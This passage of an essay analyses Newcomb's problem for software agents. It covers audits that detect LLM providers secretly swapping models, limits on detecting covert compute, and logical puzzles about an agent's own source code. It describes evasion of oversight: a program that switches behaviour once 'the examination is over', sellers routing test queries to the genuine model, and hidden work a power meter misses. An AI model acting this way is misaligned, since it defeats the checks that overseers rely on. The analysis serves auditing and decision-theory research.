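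Repeating runs on other questions can't reveal an alteration that takes effect only in front of the boxes.

### Can outsiders tell when a company swaps the model?

Companies that sell access to language models have a financial reason to advertise one model and run a smaller or compressed one. Customers usually see only the text of the answers, so researchers have studied how well an outsider can detect a substitution without the company's help.

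In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that the auditor has a genuine copy of the model a company advertises. For each of 100 ordinary user questions, the auditor gets one answer from the company and 100 from the genuine copy. The auditor scores every answer by how unexpected its words are to the genuine model, then finds where the company's answer ranks among the others. If the company is using the same model, every rank is equally likely. If too many of the company's answers rank near the top or the middle, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

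Zhu and colleagues also considered companies that answer only some questions with the substitute. They varied this share from none to all and calculated the average detection rate:

| Advertised model | Compressed to 4 bits | Compressed to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion weights | 39% | 5% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 64% | 13% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 59% | 5% |

The test was set to give false alarms 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 5% means it detected nothing. The rate was 86% to 90% when the company secretly added instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

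Cai and colleagues had similar difficulty detecting 8-bit compression. They trained programs to tell a compressed model's answers from the original's, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Another statistical test had some success with larger models. But when the company mixed the answers so that only 20% came from the compressed model, the test detected the mixture no more often than it gave false alarms.

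A newer method can detect some mixtures of different models. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a model for random digits or coin tosses, because each model's answers are skewed in a characteristic way. For pairs of models that differed enough in preliminary tests, they detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of the answers came from the substitute, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. When they compared companies offering the same model, they found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to compression and differences in the software that does the arithmetic. A detected difference therefore doesn't show that a company has substituted another model.

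Some sellers appear to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 models offered by unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a test that identifies models from their answers, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, one advertised model got about 37% right through the resellers and 84% through the official service. According to the study, a match with another model is evidence of identity but not proof, and a seller who passes once may change models later.

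Failing to detect a small change may not matter much for prediction. The copy condition rules out only alterations that affect the choice, and a lightly compressed model may well choose the same number of boxes as the original. The tests are less reliable against a dishonest seller. Cai and colleagues point out that a company could recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model, while giving customers a different one.

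### What else is the machine running?

A signature or a proof can show that a machine ran A, but not that it ran nothing else. In the last row of the first table, the owner could produce a valid proof that A returned "one box" while the hidden program took both boxes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that issue receipts for the computations they run, lists secretly added computation as an open problem.

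One proposal is to leave the machine no spare capacity for other work. The predictor finds out how much computing the machine can do, subtracts what A needs, and gives it puzzles that use up the rest. The puzzles must be hard to solve but easy to check. Cryptocurrency mining uses such puzzles, in which a computer tries inputs until it finds one whose hash begins with enough zeros.

Suppose a machine can calculate a billion hashes a second, and the predictor asks for inputs whose hashes begin with 20 zero bits. About one input in 1,048,576 qualifies, so the machine should find about 954 a second. If it spent a tenth of its capacity on something else, it would find only about 858, and the predictor would soon notice. But the owner may have understated the machine's speed, found a faster way to calculate hashes, or connected another computer to help. The method also detects only hidden programs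 that need a lot of computation. Replacing "one box" with "two boxes" takes only a few steps, too few to visibly change the number of solutions.

Filling the memory can also deal with small programs. The predictor sends the machine as much random data as its memory can hold, and the machine returns a hash that it can calculate only if it kept all the data. The data must then have overwritten any hidden program, so the predictor can install A on an empty machine. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven similar methods on three small devices with at most 440 kilobytes of memory. The methods were practical, although slow devices could need several seconds.

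Most of these methods assume that the device can't get help from another computer, which could store the random data for it. Newer methods time the device's replies so closely that it can't get help from a distant one. But they may not guarantee that the device has erased everything. In an example with 8 kilobytes of memory and 71 timed replies, the guarantee covers 90% of the memory if the device's chance of cheating is kept to at most one in a thousand. The remaining 800 bytes or so could easily hold a program that changes one answer.

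Hidden work on a large machine uses electricity, so a predictor might look for it with a power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. The owner can reduce the energy the declared work needs, for example by choosing different numbers to multiply, and use the saved energy for hidden work. In the worst case, a predictor with only the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. With the strictest extra checks, which include repeating the declared work, the limit falls to 5.9%, which is still about 18 trillion operations a second at the chip's usual peak speed.

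Controlling what hidden code can affect is probably easier than ruling it out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center, and acknowledges that this doesn't directly prevent hidden work, only the export of its results. Preventing the export may be enough in Newcomb's problem. Other programs can run on the machine without affecting the forecast if the boxes respond only to an answer that a trusted chip has signed as A's output, and if nothing else on the machine can change A's input or memory.

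### Changes after the examination

A program can be exactly what its owner claims during the examination and something else by the time it chooses. The change may be the program's own doing:

```
limit = 90

def J(trust, message):
    global limit
    if message == "the examination is over":
        limit = 100
    elif trust >= limit:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "two boxes"
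```

With `trust` at 99, J one-boxes while `limit` is 90. When J detects that the examination is over, it raises `limit` to 100 and two-boxes from then on. Other programs rewrite their own files, but changing a stored number has the same effect here and is easier to follow.

A careless predictor simulates only J's response to the notice about the boxes, so it forecasts one-boxing and fills the opaque box. J then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A careful predictor simulates everything that happens to J after the examination, including the earlier message. It sees `limit` change, forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so J gets $1,000. Without the edit, J would get $1,000,000 from either predictor. The edit therefore earns J an extra $1,000 if the predictor is careless and costs it $999,000 if the predictor is careful.

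J already contained the cause of the change when the predictor examined it, so the predictor had to simulate the change too. The careless predictor had all the code it needed but wrongly assumed that J would stay the same.

Suppose instead that A contains no such instruction, and an engineer whom the predictor has never examined breaks in and changes 90 to 100. The predictor forecast that A would one-box, and without the change it would have. The altered program, which takes both boxes, is a different agent for the purposes of prediction, even if it is on the same machine and everyone still calls it A. No further study of A could have revealed what the engineer would do.

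A predictor may know how often programs are changed after it examines them without knowing which ones. Suppose 50 programs one-box and 50 two-box, and outsiders then edit five of the one-boxers to two-box. A predictor that relies on the original code is right about all 45 remaining one-boxers but only 50 of the 55 two-boxers (about 91%).

Whether a cause counts as outside depends on what the predictor could have examined. Suppose A's owner asks the engineer to make the edit the next day, then deletes every record of the request from the machine. A predictor that examines only the machine will predict one-boxing. One that also examines the engineer can find the plan and predict two-boxing, because the system it simulates now includes the engineer. In principle, that system could be extended to include anyone who might telephone the engineer.

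To keep the system small, the predictor can disconnect the machine and lock the room before examining the code. It can also get a new signature from a trusted chip when the program makes its choice. The new signature comes too late to correct the forecast, but the predictor can cancel the payment if the hash has changed.

Neal's isolated rooms serve the same purpose for people by keeping out anything that wasn't there during the examination, such as a new argument from a friend. A participant may still recall a grudge while deliberating, but the grudge was already there when the participant was examined.

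## Can an agent trust a listing of its own source code?

An agent can work out its own source code if its author wrote it to do so, or someone can show it a listing. Only in the second case does the agent depend on someone else's honesty, but even an accurate listing can lead it to choose badly.

### A program that contains its own text

A program can hold its own full text without an endless series of copies because it can use one piece of text twice:

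```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (`%r`) where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks. (In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) The result, `me`, is the exact text of all three lines. The third line prints the length of that text, 67 characters, but it could instead search a description of the world for other copies of the program. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.

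Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that any program can have this kind of self-knowledge. Let Q be any program that takes a listing and an observation y. Then there is a program p such that, for every y:

p(y) = Q(p, y)

The program p does whatever Q would do if given the listing of p. A programmer can therefore write an agent as if it had access to its own listing, and the theorem guarantees that a version with that access exists.

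Nobody has to give such a program its own listing. The listing can still become wrong if an engineer edits the third line without updating the template, because `me` would then describe the program as it was before the edit.

A listing that an agent receives from outside is evidence about its source code, and it could be wrong. The agent can test it by running the listed program on past observations and comparing the results with the choices it remembers making. But a false listing that differs from the true code only in how it handles the present decision would pass every such test. A signature from a trusted chip would help if the agent could be sure that nobody had altered the message before it arrived.

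### The robot that learns its code

Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the theory of agents, describes a robot that studies physics and discovers that it is a robot with source code "A" (not the five-line program A). It believes that it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it simulates A with the observations it had at the time, and the simulation returns X. But the robot remembers thinking that it could have done Y, which raises the question of what would have happened if it had.

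The robot faces the same question before it chooses. To compare X with Y, it has to estimate what each would lead to, including the one that, given its code, it will never do.

One answer is to imagine a world in which the robot's code is still A but A returns Y. Writers on decision theory call this a logical counterfactual. The code and the observations determine what A returns, just as arithmetic determines the product of 7 and 8, so the imagined world contradicts itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that decision theory needs such worlds anyway, because a deterministic agent has to evaluate actions that it will not take. In their example, we can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equaled NP (roughly, if every puzzle with an easily checked solution were easy to solve), and the description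 would still seem right if somebody proved that P and NP differ. But they have no general method for such reasoning and are not sure that a satisfactory one exists.

Taylor objects, as Schwarz did against FDT, that anything follows from a contradiction. A commenter replied that people consider hypotheticals all the time, presumably by keeping them in a mental sandbox, apart from what they know about the real world. Taylor answered that the contradiction arises inside the sandbox, where A returns Y by assumption and X by calculation.

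Another commenter recommended deleting facts before adding the new supposition. To ask what would have happened if a vase had not broken, we first remove the fact that it broke and any facts that imply it. This avoids the contradiction, but we have to choose what to delete. For the robot, we could delete the fact that its code is A or the rules for running A, and the choice may change the answer.

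### No fact of the matter

Taylor calls her first alternative counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, the robot did X, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had done Y. Before choosing, the robot didn't know what it would do, and it could compare statements such as "if I do Y, I get at least $5". These are material conditionals, which are false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. So once the robot has done X, every conditional that begins "if I did Y" is true, even "if I did Y, I got a billion dollars".

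Taylor worries that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. An observer with a faster computer may already know that the robot will do X, which makes the conditionals about Y useless to that observer. A commenter saw no serious problem, because the agent that knows more is closer to being right. But the observer that knows more is the one that can't use the conditionals, so the reply doesn't really answer the worry.

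abramdemski, who is Abram Demski, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, thinks that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead. The usual definition of these fails for an action the agent is certain not to take, because it divides zero by zero. He would treat conditional probability as a basic notion that needs no such definition.

### Different code

Taylor's other alternative is policy-dependent source code. Program A does not do Y after seeing the listing A. If the robot had done Y, its code would have been different, such as B, and an accurate listing would have shown that code. The imagined world is consistent because it never contains a robot that runs A and does Y. It differs from the real world in the past as well as the future, since the programmers must have written different code. Taylor accepts that this difference may go back to chance events, the initial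 state of the universe or the laws of physics.

Many programs do Y, and Taylor agrees that her proposal doesn't settle which one the robot should imagine, though she thinks the choice often makes no difference. A commenter suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation, and Taylor considers this one version of her idea.

Demski's objection is harder to answer. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays $10, and right, which pays $5. Its code makes it go left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world that produced a program which goes right despite all this experience. That world might be very different from ours, and going right might pay $100 there. The robot would then go right and get $5.

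Demski also imagines programs with built-in exceptions. After at least N turns, such a program goes right if it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs pay extremely well, one of the programs will probably be attractive by about N = 10. The robot could then never learn to go left more than 90% of the time, which would limit it to an average of $9.50 a turn. Demski admits that he is guessing at how the robot would reason, since Taylor had not specified a full decision procedure.

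Taylor replied that the impossible world is even stranger. If a program built to maximize its earnings goes right, then either going right pays best, or the program is maximizing something else, or it is not a maximizer. A logical counterfactual requires the first, which she finds the hardest to believe. Demski found her idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in his example. His objection seems to stand, because Taylor gives a good reason to doubt logical counterfactuals but no reason to expect that payoffs in worlds with unusual programs would match those in the real one.

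### Steering a robot with a false listing

So far, the robot's listing has been accurate. Now suppose that the robot's code is A, and that it does X on seeing listing A and Y on seeing listing B. A technician who knows this decides which listing it sees:

| Listing | Robot's choice | Robot gets | Technician gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | X | $100 | $0 |
| B (false) | Y | $40 | $60 |

The technician shows the robot B and gains $60 at its expense, without touching its code or the payoffs.

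The robot may never find out that the listing is false. Suppose program B would also do Y on seeing listing B. If the robot later simulates B with the observations it had, the simulation returns Y, which is what the robot did, so the false listing passes the test.

*Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about a predictor that announces its forecasts. If an agent would fulfil several different forecasts, the predictor can choose the agent's action by choosing which forecast to announce. But the agent's own policy determines how it responds to each announcement. The robot has four possible policies:

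| On seeing A | On seeing B | What the technician shows | Robot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Either | $100 |
| X | Y | B | $40 |
| Y | X | A | $40 |
| Y | Y | Either | $40 |

The robot gets $100 only if it does X regardless of what the listing says. A robot that ignores all listings can't be steered this way, but it also can't use a true listing to recognize that a predictor is simulating it.

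The false listing causes a different problem for each of the three answers to Taylor's question:

- **Logical counterfactuals.** The robot that sees B imagines a world in which B returns X. But the robot runs A, so this tells it nothing about its own choice. If it follows FDT, it will look for the places where something computes B and overlook a predictor that is simulating A.
- **Counterfactual nonrealism.** Before choosing, the robot may use the listing to prove that it will do Y. Any conditional that begins "if I do X" then seems true, including "if I do X, I get nothing", and the robot may do Y for that reason. Afterwards, there is supposedly no fact about what it would have received for doing X, so it is hard to say that the lie cost it $60.
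- **Policy-dependent source code.** The robot reasons that if it did X, it would have different code and would have seen a different listing. But the technician chooses the listing, and may show B to a robot that always does X.

Nonrealists have a reasonable reply about the $60. In her exchange with Demski, Taylor said that what a program returns for a given sensory input is an ordinary logical fact. We can therefore say that A returns X when it receives listing A, and under the rules of the example, X pays $100.

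Taylor's policy-dependent view can also be repaired, because what the robot sees still depends on its policy. If the robot would do Y only after seeing A, it will see A. This dependence now comes from the technician's plans, so the robot needs a theory of who is showing it the listing and why.

A robot that suspects the listing is false can consistently imagine doing X after seeing B, because its code would then not be B. But it may judge X by whatever else it expects to be true if somebody has deceived it. In a similar example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent is confident that it will go left and thinks it could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It avoids going right because it associates that with being damaged, even if there is nothing wrong with the path.

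### The five-and-ten problem

An agent with a perfectly accurate listing can fail at a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent has its own code and the code of its world, which pays it whatever bill it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."

The agent takes the $5 bill if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 is worth less.

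The reason is Löb's theorem, which also explained why cousin_it's program would return 1. If □P means that P has a proof in the agent's formal system, the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. Now let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0":

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof. Because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
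3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and a material conditional with a false first part is true.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent has all the code that this argument relies on, so its formal system can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
6. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

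Every step is valid, and P is true. But P is true only because the agent takes the $5, so P is a bad reason for taking the $5. Writers on the subject call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have received.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* suggests a possible confusion between what the agent's formal system can prove and what the agent's own search finds. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains why this distinction matters. It considers an agent that looks for a proof about each action and keeps the first one it finds. To complete the argument, the agent must know something about its search order, for example that it would find "if I take the $10, I get $0" before any other claim about the $10. Otherwise, the same reasoning could also prove that it takes the $10,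 which would be a contradiction. The agent in the steps above doesn't need to know its search order because it acts on any proof with x greater than y.

Real computers may still be vulnerable even though they can't search forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed.

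An agent that acted on the shortest proofs it could find would take the $10 here, because it can easily read the true payoffs from the code. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that this depends on how simple the world is. If the world runs a long calculation before paying the $10, the proof based on the true payoffs gets longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't involve that calculation.

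The same post describes an agent that accepts proofs from a separate program and checks them for errors. If that program is malicious, it can make the agent take the worse option by supplying a spurious proof. The proof is mathematically valid, so the agent's check finds no errors. The program can therefore steer the agent without lying, whereas the technician had to lie about the robot's code.

### Stopping the agent from proving its own choice

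Vladimir_Nesov proposed a repair called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. As with Nesov's rule for the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent should never have to follow through, because doing so would make the proof's conclusion false. The agent therefore can't prove that it won't take the $10 and derive from that that the $10 is worthless.

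Benson-Tilsen shows that, for the agents he considers, only a search that starts with the best conceivable outcome for every action guarantees the best choice. Such a search has the same effect as playing chicken. He still finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately limits its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

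Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that also checks outcomes from best to worst. Given a description of the world and a listing of the agent, it returns the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is checking. If the formal system is consistent and the listing is the procedure's own, it gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. With any other listing, it can fail. In their example, the actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the listed program always returns Low. The procedure can prove that this program does not return Med, so it can also prove "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3", because a conditional with a false condition is true. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

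Soares and Fallenstein were writing about giving advice to other programs, but their example also applies to false listings. If somebody convinced an agent using this procedure that it was the program that always returns Low, the agent would choose Med and get 2 instead of 3. The repair therefore works only for an agent that already has the right listing.

The forum post *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes another cost of playing chicken. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays away. A troll blows up the bridge, which costs the agent 10, if it crosses only because of the chicken rule. This agent uses probabilities, so its rule is to cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value and stays away if there is a tie. It then reasons as follows:

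1. Suppose that there is a proof that crossing costs 10, and that I cross anyway.
2. I would have expected crossing to be worse than staying away, so I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll would then blow up the bridge, and crossing would cost 10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing costs 10, crossing does cost 10.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent never crosses, even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely many times before it found this proof and stopped. One commenter thought much the same reasoning was sane, at least for an agent that crosses only when it has proved that crossing is a good idea. The reply was that this is like rejecting a chess move because only a mad player would make it, even though nobody can know a move is mad before working out what it leads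 to.

### Other repairs

An agent could learn the consequences of its actions by occasionally choosing one at random. This is called epsilon-exploration, and it works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. An unpredictable, one-off theft might do the agent no harm, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a policy of stealing. By exploring, the agent learns what happens when it steals unexpectedly, but it needs to know what happens to agents that steal as a rule.

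Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the problem. A logical inductor gets its probabilities from imaginary traders that bet on statements. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that uses conditional bets to control what the agent expects from each action. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on the action the agent takes are accurate and its bets on the action not taken never count. It can therefore do the same in the next round.

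Another idea is to trust whichever conditional has the shorter proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this with an agent that can take a safe 5 or a risky action that pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes the risky action only if it can prove that the action pays 10. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can prove this only if arithmetic is inconsistent, so if it takes the risky action, it gets 0. But taking an action can't make arithmetic inconsistent, so the action would not really lead to 0.

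*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics that stay consistent when agents can form sentences about themselves. Löb's theorem depends on three assumptions: that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows by a simple "if…then" step, that it knows what it knows, and that it knows everything its logic can prove. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three and become inconsistent once agents can form such sentences. To avoid this, a logic has to give up or weaken at least one of the assumptions, so an agent using it can't draw some conclusions that seem obviously correct.

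Taylor thinks policy-dependent source code also blocks the spurious proof. The proof relies on the agent's code returning 5, and an agent that considers taking the $10 would suppose that it had different code. This has the drawback Demski identified, which is that the agent has to imagine whatever world would have produced that different code.

In later work, Taylor modeled the problem in linear logic, which treats some premises as resources that an agent uses up, like a dollar in a vending machine. Her agent can learn what its code returns only by acting, so it can't prove its choice in advance. The model doesn't work if the code has to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run it for that long and then do the opposite. This work moved Taylor tentatively back towards counterfactual nonrealism.

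The simplest repair is to keep the agent from using its own listing when it evaluates its actions. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could instead ask what would happen to any program that took the $10 in its place, and would get the right answer. The agent loses nothing by this when it is choosing between two bills on a table. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor may be simulating the agent, and an agent that can't use its own listing can't recognize itself in the simulation unless someone points it out.

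## What should an agent choose when one of the assumptions may be false?

An agent in front of the boxes rarely has proof that the predictor understood its code, simulated it faithfully and examined the version now running. An EDT agent should still take one box unless it is almost certain that one of these assumptions is false. A CDT agent takes both boxes however confident it is in the predictor, unless it thinks it might be the simulation.

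### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

If the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, EDT values the choices as follows:

- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

One-boxing is worth more when R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. This simplifies to 2R > 1.001, so R must be above 0.5005.

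The threshold is close to one half because the million is much larger than the thousand. In general, it is one half plus the ratio of the small prize to twice the large one. Neal points out that if the large prize were only ten times the small one, an accuracy above 0.55 would still be enough.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Under EDT, one-boxing is still the better choice, because its expected payoff is $600,000 and that of two-boxing is $401,000. Neal, a two-boxer himself, thinks Nozick was wrong and many people would take one box.

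The predictor may also be better at recognizing one kind of agent than the other. If it is right about one-boxers with probability R₁ and about two-boxers with probability R₂, the same calculation favors one-boxing when the average of R₁ and R₂ is above 0.5005. David Lewis used this average in 1979 to compare Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Following this rule can lead to strange choices. In an example of Neal's, R₁ is 0.2 and R₂ is 0.9, so the average is 0.55 and EDT favors one-boxing. The agent gives up a certain $1,000 even though it expects the opaque box to be empty 80% of the time, because its chance of a million would be only 10% if it took both boxes.

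### Putting a number on the doubt

Let k be the probability that all three conditions hold, so that the forecast is sure to match the choice of a deterministic agent. Suppose that if any condition fails, the forecast has nothing to do with what the agent chooses, and the opaque box is full with some default probability d. EDT then values the choices like this:

- One box: k × $1,000,000 + (1 − k) × d × $1,000,000
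- Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − k) × d × $1,000,000

The terms containing d cancel, so it doesn't matter whether a confused predictor usually fills the box or leaves it empty. One-boxing is better by k × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever k is above 0.001.

To estimate k, an agent can multiply three probabilities, as long as each takes the earlier ones into account. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the predictor understood the code. If it did, there is a 90% chance that its simulation was faithful. If both of those conditions hold, there is a 99% chance that nobody has altered the code in a way that matters. Then:

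k = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.846

| Chance of a full box if a condition fails | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $846,450 | $1,000 | $845,450 |
| 50% | $923,225 | $77,775 | $845,450 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $154,550 | $845,450 |

The second factor has to be the chance of a faithful simulation *given* that the predictor understood the code, because a predictor that misread the code is more likely to simulate it badly. Multiplying the conditions' overall chances would count some failures twice and make k too low.

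This result agrees with the accuracy threshold. The average accuracy, (R₁ + R₂)/2, equals (1 + k)/2 for any d, so it is exactly 0.5005 when k is 0.001 and about 0.92 when k is 0.846.

The calculation assumes that the agent's choice tells it nothing about whether the conditions hold. This can be false when the agent may have been altered. In the earlier example with 100 programs, outsiders edited five of the 50 one-boxers to take both boxes. A program that finds itself one-boxing can conclude that nobody has edited it. One that finds itself two-boxing has a 5 in 55 chance of being an edited program with a full box, so it expects about $91,900. EDT still rates one-boxing far higher, and would recommend two-boxing only if more than 99.9% of the two-boxers were edited one-boxers.

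### Failures that reverse the forecast

Some failures are worse than a random forecast. If a technician wires the predictor's computer to the boxes backwards, the opaque box will be empty when the forecast is one-boxing and full when it is two-boxing.

Let r be the probability of a failure that reverses the result in this way, and suppose that all other failures still make the forecast independent of the choice. One-boxing is then better in expectation by (k − r) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive only if k exceeds r by more than 0.001.

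With k at 0.846, one-boxing is better by $691,900 even if every failure reverses the forecast. If k is only 0.3, the better choice depends on how failures affect the forecast. One-boxing is better by $299,000 if they make the forecast independent of the agent's choice, but two-boxing is better by $401,000 if they all reverse it. When every failure reverses the forecast, k is the predictor's accuracy, so the threshold for one-boxing is again 0.5005.

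Occasional mistakes have the same effect. Neal imagines a highly accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who makes random errors when filling the boxes. If the assistant fills the boxes wrongly 30% of the time, an otherwise perfect predictor's accuracy falls to 0.7, which is still well above the threshold.

### Why k makes no difference to CDT

A CDT agent may have an estimate of k, but the estimate doesn't affect its choice. A higher k makes the opaque box's contents more likely to match the agent's choice, but the choice still doesn't cause the contents. Taking both boxes therefore adds $1,000 to whatever the agent would get from the opaque box alone, whether or not the conditions hold.

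Neal defends this verdict with a story by the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a gene. People with one variant tend to one-box, and people with the other tend to two-box. After the predictor has filled the boxes, you get an unexpected chance to pay $500 for a test that shows which variant you have, and therefore what is in the opaque box. Pollock takes it as uncontroversial that you should take both boxes once you know the result, whatever it is. Neal argues that, if so, you might as well take both boxes now and save the $500.

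Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the test changes the problem. After the test, your choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so it isn't inconsistent to choose differently. This is a fair defense of EDT's consistency, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks evidence about a box you can't affect is never a reason to leave money behind.

An EDT agent that learns the three conditions hold, but not what is in the box, will still take one box. If it learns instead that a failure has made the forecast independent of its choice, it will take both and gain $1,000. With k at 0.846, finding out is worth about $154 on average to the EDT agent and nothing to a CDT agent, which would take both boxes anyway. So it isn't worth spending much to settle doubts about the predictor's competence.

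### When the agent may be the simulation

CDT's verdict can change if the predictor runs a simulation so good that the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. Neal sets out what the real agent receives in each case:

| | You are real and the forecast is one-boxing | You are real and the forecast is two-boxing | You are simulated and the real agent one-boxes | You are simulated and the real agent two-boxes |
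|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If you are real, taking one box loses $1,000, as usual. If you are simulated, it causes the predictor to fill the real box, which gains the real agent $1,000,000. Let s be the probability that you are the simulation. The causal advantage of one-boxing is:

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

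One-boxing has the higher expected payoff, even under CDT, when s, the agent's probability of being the simulation, is above 1/1001. Neal sets s at one half because there is one real agent and one simulated agent, and the agent can't tell which one it is. The expected payoff of one-boxing is then $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing.

EDT puts the advantage at $999,000 × R, which is nearly twice CDT's figure when the simulation is almost perfect. EDT's figure is higher because CDT counts only the effect of one agent's choice, while EDT also treats that choice as evidence that the other agent has probably made the same one, and counts the gain from that too. If both agents choose as CDT recommends, their gains of $499,500 each add up to the full $999,000.

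The argument requires the simulated agent to care whether the real one gets the money. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after it has the answer, so the simulated agent won't be able to spend any money itself. An agent that cared only about itself should choose as though it were real, because if it is simulated, its choice doesn't affect what happens to it. CDT would then again recommend taking both boxes.

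Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure that they aren't the real participant. He even doubts that it is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute. Anyone who cared only about themselves, and not about people who closely resemble them, would then have no reason to care about their own future self. That seems too strong, since people can care about their own future for reasons other than resemblance. But the argument works even if the simulated agent cares very little about the real one. If s is one half, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as the simulated agent values a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent for itself.

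Many people find one-boxing obviously right when the predictor is almost never wrong. They count this in EDT's favor, but Neal concludes that the intuition favors neither EDT nor CDT. He believes only a simulation could predict people that accurately, and if so, CDT recommends one-boxing too. This is a good argument about people if he is right about what accurate prediction requires, but it doesn't apply to a predictor that proves what a program such as D will do, because the two theories still disagree there.

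### How likely is the agent to be the simulation?

The value of s is less obvious when the predictor may not have run a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor could achieve this by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box, and if tails, it simulates the agent and predicts correctly.

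An agent facing the boxes could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulated agent after tails. Philosophers disagree about what probabilities to give these three possibilities. The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether researchers wake a woman once or twice, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening.

"Halfers" say that the agent would face the boxes whichever way the coin landed, so it learns nothing about the coin from finding itself there. Tails still has a probability of one half, which the agent divides equally between being real and being simulated, so s is one quarter. "Thirders" say that if the procedure took place many times, the three situations would come up equally often, so each has a probability of one third.

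For this predictor, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. Under CDT, one-boxing is better by $249,250 if s is one quarter and by about $332,667 if s is one third. From an outside point of view, one-boxing is also the better policy, worth $750,000 on average against $251,000 for two-boxing.

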